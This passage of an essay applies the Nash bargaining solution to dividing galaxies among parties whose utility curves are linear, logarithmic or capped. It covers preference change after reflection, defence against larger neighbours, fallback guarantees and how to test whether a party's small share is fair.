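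Reflection could also lead a resource-hungry party to want less, and it could then give some resources back. Taking too little is harder to correct, because the party would have to ask others for more.

The unused galaxies therefore have some value even to a party that doesn't want them yet. Suppose the capped party thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of coming to value resources linearly after more reflection, and that full satisfaction would be equally good either way. With 1 per cent of the universe, which is enough to satisfy its current values, its expected satisfaction is about 90 per cent. With half, it is 95 per cent, so the spare galaxies are worth about five percentage points to it.

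If the division is permanent, Nash's rule gives the party none of these spare galaxies. The party's average utility curve is nearly the same as that of the earlier party with a small linear goal, which also got exactly 1 per cent.

The answer is very different if the agreement can depend on what the party later comes to want. Suppose it gets 1 per cent if it remains capped and a share *y* if it becomes linear. Its expected satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.1*y*, and its opponent's is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × (1 − *y*), so the Nash solution maximises

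(0.9 + 0.1*y*) × (0.991 − 0.1*y*).

This is largest when *y* is 0.455. The party would have only 1 per cent of the universe for now but could claim more than 45 per cent if it changed its mind. That right would lower its opponent's satisfaction by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

Such an option would be hard to honour. The party's opponent might settle the galaxies before the party had finished reflecting, and nobody could then fairly remove billions of inhabitants to make room. If nobody settled the galaxies, the expansion of space would carry some of them out of reach. There would also be disputes about whether the party had really changed its mind.

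Galaxies also bring influence. A party with 1 per cent of the universe may have everything it wants and still be unable to defend it against a neighbour with 99 per cent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the two will certainly fight later, the winner will take everything, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the galaxies. The capped party will then be fully satisfied if it wins and get nothing if it loses. Its utility therefore equals its share once it has at least 1 per cent, and the Nash solution gives it half the universe.

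A party can have satiable aims and still need almost unlimited resources to protect them. Reliable courts or joint defences would reduce that need, and might satisfy that party better than billions of empty galaxies. But without them, it is misleading to say the party loses nothing by accepting 1 per cent.

### Finding out why a share is small

To judge whether a small share is fair, it helps to ask why the party accepts it. The party may already have what it wants, or it may fear getting nothing. It may not have thought carefully, or somebody may have described its values badly.

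Offering a party with a small share more galaxies for free is a good way to check whether its wants are satisfied. The offer should include secure ownership and the right to use the galaxies later. If the party still doesn't want them, its small share probably reflects satisfied wants. The majority that wants only its utopia in the Milky Way might well refuse. The parties with square root and logarithmic utility functions would accept at once, so settling for less doesn't show that they had enough.

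The effect of fear appears when a party has something to fall back on. Suppose an arbitrator guarantees each modest party 1 per cent of the universe if the talks fail, while its linear opponent would still get nothing. The table shows how this changes the modest party's Nash share.

| Curve | Share with nothing to fall back on | Share with 1% guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50.5% |
| Square root | 33.3% | 37.4% |
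| Logarithmic | 8.1% | 24% |
| Smoothly saturating | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Capped | 1% | 1% |

The guarantee nearly triples the logarithmic party's share, so most of that party's original weakness in bargaining came from the risk of ending up with almost nothing. The guarantee makes no difference to the capped party. The comparison can't show whether the logarithmic party was timid or badly needed its first galaxies, but neither would be a good reason to give it less.

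Weak reflection is harder to detect, because a party may be confident about values it has hardly examined. One could ask whether it has heard the best arguments for wanting more, whether it understands how much it is giving up, and whether its answer stays the same over time. It also matters who provided the arguments it heard, since an opponent that wants more resources would benefit from persuading it to want less. If the answers are unclear, a temporary agreement or an option to claim more later is easier to defend than a permanent division.

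A poor description of a party's values can make even a well-informed party look more modest than it is. Its utility curve may record how many galaxies it wants to own but omit its concern about suffering in everyone else's. The curve may also average over people who disagree. If most members want one galaxy each and a few want billions, a negotiator who reports the typical member's values will give away what the few cared about. Another check, based on the grapefruit survey, is to ask whether the division would still seem fair if the same numbers described a need or a belief instead of a taste.

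An arbitrator may be unable to answer these questions. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, notes earlier findings that an equal division gives the highest expected welfare when people are risk-averse and anyone is equally likely to have any of the possible tastes. Losing galaxies hurts a party with diminishing returns more than gaining the same number would help it, so an arbitrator who can't tell the parties apart does best on average by giving them equal shares. Tesfatsion extends the analysis to people who also have subsistence needs, and considers a rule that meets those needs first and divides the rest equally.
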